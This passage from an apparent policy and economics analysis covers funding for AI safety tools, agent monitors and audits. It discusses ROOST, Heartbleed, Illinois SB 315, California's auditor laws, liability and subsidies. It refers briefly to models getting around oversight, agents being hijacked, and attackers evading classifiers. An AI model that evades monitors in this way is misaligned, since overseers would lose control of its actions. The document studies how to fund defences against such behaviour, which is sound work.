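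Some of the companies' gains are easy to identify. Several American states sued Roblox in 2025 over children's safety on its platform, so Roblox has a strong reason to be seen supporting better tools. Platforms also gain when other platforms become safer, because an abuser whom one service fails to stop may contact children on another. And companies that expect stricter child safety laws would probably rather comply using shared software than each build their own.

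The sponsors' interests may also affect what ROOST builds. Its board chair at launch was Discord's chief legal officer. Platforms and the public largely agree on the cause of child safety, and the law already imposes duties in that area. Platforms would have less reason to fund a tool that exposed their own failings. In November 2026, however, ROOST began independent research into how accurately existing tools detect child abuse material. Publishing unflattering results about its partners' tools would be some evidence that the funders do not control its work.

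### Best shot, weakest link and total effort

A privileged group or a consortium can supply a good classifier, but the protection people get also depends on who installs it. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts combine into a public good. Hal Varian applied them to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004).

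| Case | The result depends on | Example | Whose effort decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The largest single effort | One accurate classifier that everyone can copy | The party with the most to gain for its cost |
| Weakest link | The smallest single effort | Ten firms' agents that share a database | The party with the least to gain for its cost |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Many deployers that each block fraudulent emails | The party with the most to gain for its cost |

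Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low island where each citizen looks after one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. His best-shot example was missile batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single hit saves everyone.

A free classifier is mostly a best-shot public good, meaning that its benefit depends on the best version anyone builds. Once one is good enough, a second of the same kind adds little. The main danger is that each firm waits for another to build it, or that several build it at once without knowing of each other's work, as François and colleagues found had happened with safety tools.

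Installing the classifier can be a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten firms' agents share a customer database, and an attacker will copy all of it unless every firm has installed the classifier, which is free but costs $5,000 to set up. A leak would cost nine of the firms $20,000 each and the tenth only $3,000, so the tenth does not install it. The classifier is then useless to the other nine, each of which would have been $15,000 better off if all ten had installed it.

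A payment of only $2,000 would persuade the tenth firm, and any of the others would gain by covering it alone. The group is privileged, but only if its members know which firm is the weak link. Varian found that adding members makes a system less reliable in the weakest-link case and more reliable in the total-effort case. If a thousand firms shared a database, at least one would very likely not make the effort.

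Total effort better describes most harm to outsiders, because each deployer that installs a guardrail prevents some harm whatever the others do. In Varian's model, the most motivated party does all the work and the rest free-ride. No single deployer can do all the work here, since a bank, for example, can put a guardrail on its own agents but not on other deployers' agents.

Suppose 100 firms could install a guardrail, and their gains from it are spread evenly from zero to $10,000. Each installation benefits outsiders as much as it benefits the firm. Each firm would spend $5,000 to set up and maintain the guardrail, plus $3,000 for a commercial licence.

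| | Firms that install it |
|---|---|
| Commercial licence | 20 |
| Free licence | 50 |
| Best for everyone, counting outsiders | 75 |

Making the guardrail free more than doubles its use, but 25 firms that should install it still do not. They would install it if set-up and upkeep cost half as much.

This explains why ROOST spends so much effort on work other than writing new software. For version 1.0 of Coop, it rewrote the documentation, simplified installation and let users make some changes through menus instead of in the database. Kyodo had struggled with incomplete instructions in an earlier version, and ROOST's volunteers helped it find the faults. According to ROOST's *Osprey 1.1.0*, that version of Osprey lays the groundwork for plain-language questions because new teams find its rule language hard to learn.

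Even so, a small team has little time to spare. If Kyodo's $260 a month is 60 percent below the alternatives, those would cost about $650, and Coop saves Kyodo $390 a month. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, spending four more hours a month on Coop than on a paid service would cancel that saving.

### OpenSSL and the cost of upkeep

OpenSSL is a free code library that encrypts connections between computers, and a large share of the world's websites relied on it in 2014. In April of that year, researchers disclosed a bug they called Heartbleed. A computer could ask a server to repeat a short message and lie about its length. If it sent one word and claimed to have sent 64,000 characters, the server would return the word followed by whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The bug had been in the released code for two years. Netcraft, an internet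 research company, estimated that the bug affected about half a million secure web servers.

Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances that month in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*. The project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Commercial contracts brought in more, but customers paid for the work they needed, which rarely included reviewing old code. In the week after the disclosure, about 200 people donated, mostly $5 or $10 each, and the total including pledges was about $9,000. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time developers.

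A dollar a year from each vulnerable server would have paid for five developers at $100,000 each. Nobody could collect the money, because the server owners could use OpenSSL for free and many would not have known they depended on it.

Less than three weeks after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. A dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.6 million in total. The initiative's early grants included money for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

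Any of these companies could have paid for a developer before 2014, and at least some would probably have gained more than the salary. They may have been a privileged group without realising it. Upkeep is easy to overlook because unmaintained software usually keeps working, and each user can assume that such an important project already has enough staff.

The Linux Foundation's successor to the initiative is the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which announced new members and more resources on AI security in November 2026 (OpenSSF, 2026). Other funds pay projects directly. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, started its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects, or $10,000 each, along with training. Each grant pays for roughly a month of an experienced engineer's time, which could cover a security review but would not have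 given OpenSSL the permanent staff that Marquess wanted.

Guardrails may need even more upkeep than encryption code. Attackers look for wording that a classifier does not recognise, so the classifier can become less effective even if nobody changes it. François and colleagues add that new uses of AI appear so quickly that safety tools struggle to keep up.

ROOST has worked on this problem from the start. In June 2025 it took over from the Technology Coalition, an industry body, in running support sessions for Meta's free software that recognises known abuse images, according to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*. François (2025) reported in *ROOST in Review* that ROOST had also revived several abandoned projects by the end of that year. More than 50 people have contributed to Coop. But ROOST's initial budget runs only to early 2029, and sponsors can lose interest. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making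 the internet safer* described ROOST's launch as an exception at a time when platforms were retreating from safety work and Meta was switching off some of its automated checks.

### Whether free tools drive out paid ones

A free tool can take customers from a paid one, or save the paid tool's maker the cost of building the basics. Suppose a start-up could build a complete review system for $300,000 and sell it for $400,000, making $100,000. If Coop provides the basic system free, customers will pay the start-up only for what it adds. If it adds features worth $150,000 that cost $100,000 to build on top of Coop, it still makes $50,000. If those features are worth only $80,000, it should stay out of the market. A company that spent its $300,000 just before the free version came out would probably never recover the money.

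There is no good measurement yet of which effect is larger for safety tools. The company that cut its spending by 95 percent may previously have paid an outside supplier. Kyodo was replacing a system it had built itself, so no supplier lost a sale. Cinder sells moderation software and joined ROOST as a partner at its launch, which suggests it did not see free tools mainly as a threat.

Musubi gives away PolicyLM and sells moderation services. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a guide that ROOST and Musubi wrote together to help safety teams choose between free models by accuracy and cost. A team that reads the guide may not need to buy anything, or may decide to pay Musubi to do the work. Promptfoo found paying customers in a similar way.

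Evidence from software in general is more encouraging. In *Open source software and global entrepreneurship* (2023), Nataliya Langburd Wright, Frank Nagle and Shane Greenstein compared countries and found that where more people contributed to open-source projects on GitHub, more new technology companies appeared the following year. Their results concern whole economies, though, and a free product could still ruin the firms that compete with it directly.

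A free tool can also weaken the incentive to fund other free tools. ROOST's users had repeatedly asked for an openly licensed classifier that could recognise new child abuse images. OpenAI's classifier gives approved platforms much of what they wanted, so donors have less reason to pay for an open one. But OpenAI decides who may use its classifier and could withdraw it.

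## Illinois's audit law and other ways to create paying customers

Donors pay ROOST to supply tools that many small platforms could not afford. A government can also create paying customers by law. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

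### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Probably fewer than ten companies meet both tests. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

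From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. The company pays for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the findings.

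The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of it. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims of an AI system cannot sue under the Act.

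The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has kept its own promises, so a developer that promises little will find the audit easy to pass. The fine for breaking a promise also gives developers a reason to write vague ones. Some public pressure discourages this, because anyone can read the framework and the developer must publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

The Act is about catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident would also have to happen in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The frauds in the first worked example, which cost 20,000 people $10 each, fall far below these thresholds.

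### California's two laws and the White House accord

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An earlier version would have created a new state commission to do this, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to hire one of these organisations, and Sen. McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

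The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and they must avoid conflicts of interest, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The two laws may reduce the lemons problem, which also affects monitors, by helping buyers tell careful auditors from careless ones, but they do little to create buyers.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of protection: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties or supervising agency and does not name the auditors. The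 companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The largest developers | Auditors who want a state designation | Anyone who sells covered audits | Six companies that signed |
| Must anyone buy an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No | The signatories promised to |
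| Date | Audits start in January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Register due by January 2029 | Signed in September 2026 |
| Who sees the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | The client | The client | A committee of the company's board |

Congress could override part of this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI endorsed in September, would require independent audits nationally, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits.

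Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, published an outline that would preserve any state laws stricter than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). By late November Congress had passed none of these proposals.

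### Whether an audit duty sells monitors and guardrails

Illinois's audit law has created customers for auditors. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year, the revenue could support a few specialist firms, but it would not support the 106 agent-monitoring companies that Y Combinator had reportedly funded.

Other parts of the Act could bring some work to tool makers. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its precautions, which should help companies that sell red-teaming. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, such as a model getting around oversight. A developer could meet that duty by buying a monitor for its own agents, and the auditor would have to consider whether the developer was using it as promised. But large developers can build monitors themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI have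 done for their coding agents.

The Act puts no duty on deployers, who are the main customers for Watcher and most of the guardrails described earlier. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for developers and the businesses that use their models, suggests that companies restrict what their AI systems are allowed to do and prepare ways to switch off autonomous functions. Deployers that follow this advice might still buy a monitor.

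The accord's first layer is closer to a monitor, since under it the companies are supposed to ensure that their models do not break into other systems in unintended ways. It would protect outsiders such as Hugging Face if the companies complied. They can use their own software for this too.

Independence rules may also force tool makers to choose between selling to a developer and auditing it. Illinois's law does not define "financial interest". If the term covers a large sales contract, a company that sells monitors to a developer could not also audit that developer. That would affect Apollo, which has the skills to do both.

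### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor wants its client to hire it again. Suppose it earns $300,000 a year in profit from a developer that will keep a friendly auditor for five years but replace a harsh one after the first report. A harsh first report then costs the auditor four years of profit, or $1.2 million. Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the findings, but neither ban affects this calculation.

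Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a remedy. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

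The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Random assignment would probably achieve less with AI. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, each has a one in three chance of getting the same client next year, so it still has a reason to please that client. Technicians can also check a chimney reading by measuring again, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

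Public payment could work without random assignment. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. It could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself, but it would then need staff who could recognise a good auditor. Some politicians want the government to do the testing as well. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. He argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

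Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a larger role for private firms in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licences of those that fail. California's SB 813 includes similar licensing but doesn't require companies to buy regulation. The main danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, and the government can prevent this only if it measures the outcomes well.

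Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found in *Both Eyes Open* that paying auditors for each fault they find can fail to make them stricter. They modelled a market like Clark and Hadfield's, in which AI companies learn how closely their regulators inspect them and adjust their behaviour.

Suppose a careful audit costs $300,000 more than a careless one. Developers break the rules only when their auditor is careless, and a careless auditor catches one breach in ten. If the government pays auditors $1 million for each breach they find, the careful auditor spends the extra $300,000 and earns nothing, because there are no breaches to find. The careless auditor earns $100,000 on average, so auditors have no reason to become careful.

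Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor unless the government learns that the auditor missed a breach it should have caught. With the same $1 million, the careful auditor keeps $700,000 after its extra costs. The careless auditor expects $550,000 if the government discovers half of the missed breaches. Careful auditing is more profitable as long as the government discovers more than a third of them. The scheme is expensive because the government pays even when nothing is wrong, and the government must still check some of the auditors' work itself.

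### Liability and insurance

In the first worked example, the monitor cost its maker $100,000 and saved outsiders $200,000. Sales to deployers covered $60,000 of the cost, and a full contribution from the model developer still left the maker $10,000 short.

Liability makes the party that caused a loss compensate the victim. If deployers had to compensate outsiders for some of their losses, a monitor that prevented those losses would save deployers money, so they would pay more for it. To make up the missing $40,000, they would have to expect to pay for a fifth of outsiders' losses, or a twentieth after a deal with the developer.

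The law usually awards victims their full losses, so these fractions are the share of victims who need to win. Winning is hard because courts must work out which agent caused the harm, and somebody who has lost $10 will not hire a lawyer. A state attorney general can act for many victims at once. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's design endangered children and other vulnerable people even though the company had advertised it as safe (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

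Liability also fails if the party that caused the harm cannot pay. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier, 2021) models this problem for a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. The platform need not be liable if firms can pay for all the harm they cause. Otherwise, making it liable gives it a reason to raise its price, which drives away harmful firms, and to spend money on finding and removing them. The best rule may make the platform pay for only part of the remaining harm. The share depends on whether the victims are customers or bystanders and on how much competition the platform has.

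In AI, the firms are deployers and the platform belongs to the model developer. A two-person start-up whose agent defrauds thousands of people may be unable to compensate them, so it makes more sense to hold the developer liable. But the developer might respond by improving its own classifier, which would protect potential victims without bringing independent tool makers any sales.

Liability can create customers for auditors more directly. Under SB 813, a court may consider that a defendant had an audit, but this does not settle the case. For a developer facing $5 million of claims, a $200,000 audit pays for itself if it cuts the chance of losing by more than four percentage points. Making the audit a complete defence would lead many more developers to buy one, but they would have less reason to prevent harm after passing.

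Insurers charge a yearly premium to cover rare losses, and can discount it for customers who use a monitor. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for agents with audits and insurance. Other insurers have pulled back from covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

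Insurance adds little in the example unless deployers are liable to outsiders. Without liability, the insurer saves only on the deployers' own losses, and those savings are at most the same $60,000. Insurance could still help the tool maker collect that sum. A seller that charges one price earns only $45,000 because the smaller deployer won't buy, but an insurer could give each deployer a discount matched to its risk. To set those discounts, the insurer must know how well each monitor works. Until it has seen enough claims to judge, it may ask only whether the customer has a monitor.

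### Purchase rules, subsidies and prizes

A regulator could require deployers to have a monitor. The tool maker could then charge the two deployers $50,000 each, which is $40,000 more in total than the monitor was worth to them. The regulator would need to know which uses are dangerous enough to justify the rule. It would also need to know what a monitor has to catch, because deployers would otherwise buy the cheapest product that met the definition. The rule would also need several competing suppliers, because a single one could charge almost anything.

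A government can apply the same rule to itself. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memo M-25-21 to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Agencies can do some of this work with their own staff, but those that buy tools become publicly funded customers for the toolmakers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave states free to set rules for deployers and for their own purchases, so these options would remain even if Congress blocked new state audit laws.

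Taxpayers, many of whom are outsiders who benefit, fund grants and tax credits. The British government announced an £11 million fund in 2025 to help companies develop better ways of testing AI systems. A grant of $40,000 would be enough for the monitor in the example, or $10,000 if the developer had contributed. A tax credit worth 40 percent of the maker's costs would have the same effect, but a start-up that makes no profit can use it only if the state pays the credit in cash.

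The agency giving a grant has to judge which tools would not exist without it, and applicants know more about that than the agency does. Tax credits require less judgement because everyone who meets the definition gets one, but more of the money goes to tools that would have been built anyway. Suppose ten tools that cost $100,000 each receive a 40 percent credit, and seven would have been built without it. The state spends $400,000, and only $120,000 of that goes to the three tools that depended on the credit.

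With a prize, the government pays after it sees the result. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair software bugs without human help. It ended in August 2025, and the winning team received $4 million. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so people who use the repaired software benefit without paying.

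The sponsor of a prize doesn't need to know who can build the tool or what it will cost, but it must be able to test the result and offer enough to attract competitors. Suppose $60,000 of the monitor's cost is for building it and $40,000 is for running it. A single entrant sure of winning needs a prize of $40,000. If two teams build monitors and each has an even chance of winning, each needs to expect at least $60,000, so the prize has to be $100,000. The losing team's work may be wasted. A prize also doesn't fund maintenance of the winning tool, which is a serious weakness for a classifier that attackers are trying to get around.

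Purchase commitments pay suppliers for products that are used. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment to subsidise vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers that met a specification and accepted a low long-run price received extra money on their early sales. Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children. The vaccines were already late in development, though, so the case is weak evidence that a commitment can start new research.

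A government could promise to buy 20 licences for the monitor at $2,000 each for public hospitals, which would supply the missing $40,000 and put the tool into wider use. A binding promise would also fix the price before anyone builds the tool, which prevents hold-up by that buyer. A model developer could protect a tool maker in the same way by committing its $30,000 in advance. The specification is hard to write because attackers may find a new way to hijack agents before the monitor is finished, whereas pneumococcal bacteria change slowly. A commitment that named specific attacks could buy a tool that stopped only old ones.

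| Instrument | Who pays | To supply the missing $40,000 | To supply the last $10,000 | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit duty on the developer | Developer | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | The harm is below the legal threshold |
| Liability | Deployers | Victims recover a fifth of their losses | They recover a twentieth | Few victims can trace the harm |
| Insurance condition | Deployers | Nothing without liability | Nothing without liability | Insurers cannot judge monitors |
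| Duty to buy | Deployers | They pay $40,000 more than their own benefit | They pay $10,000 more | Some stop using agents |
| Grant | Taxpayers | $40,000 | $10,000 | It pays for tools that would exist anyway |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | 40 percent of the maker's costs | 10 percent | The same, on a larger scale |
| Prize, two teams | Sponsor | $100,000 | $70,000 | Nobody maintains the winner |
| Purchase commitment | Taxpayers | 20 licences at $2,000 | 5 licences at $2,000 | The specification goes out of date |

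The figures assume that the tool maker first collects the full $60,000 from deployers. If it can charge only one price and earns $45,000, each gap is $15,000 larger. The last column of amounts also assumes that the developer pays the tool maker the full value of its benefit, which it will rarely do. A grant-maker who assumed a perfect deal and gave $10,000 would still leave the monitor $30,000 short.

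### The cost of strict duties

Companies that oppose these laws argue that they make AI more expensive and delay uses that would help people. A duty to buy can have this effect. Suppose the smaller deployer in the example earns $25,000 a year from its agent. The monitor would save it $15,000 but cost it $50,000, so it would lose $10,000 a year by keeping the agent, and it stops using it. The larger deployer would then have to pay the full $100,000 for a monitor worth $45,000 to it, and might stop too. If both stopped, outsiders would be safe from the agents, but the useful work would be lost. If the government paid $40,000 of the cost, the deployers could pay $45,000 and $15,000, which is what the monitor is worth to each, and neither would have a reason to stop.

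Most of these costs don't arise in Illinois. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on a $1 million audit, and start-ups are exempt. The state doesn't have to approve a model before release, so the audit need not delay its release. Gottheimer's bill could cause more delay, since the government would have 30 days to review each model and could take another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

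The stronger criticism of Illinois's law concerns the quality of the audits. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objects in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that nobody has yet established standards or methods for auditing the safety of frontier models, or certified anyone to do it. The Act says auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may not exist for this work by 2028. California's criteria are due the day Illinois's audits begin, which leaves auditors no time to learn them. Auditors could spend the first few years checking that documents are in order, at a real cost and with little gain in safety.

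Small companies have more to fear from rules that differ between states. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* that conflicting laws, such as those on chatbots and on AI in education or therapy, would hurt start-ups. Many makers of safety tools are start-ups. If every state defined an acceptable guardrail differently, a large security firm could afford to meet 50 definitions, while a company with ten staff might have to sell in only a few states.
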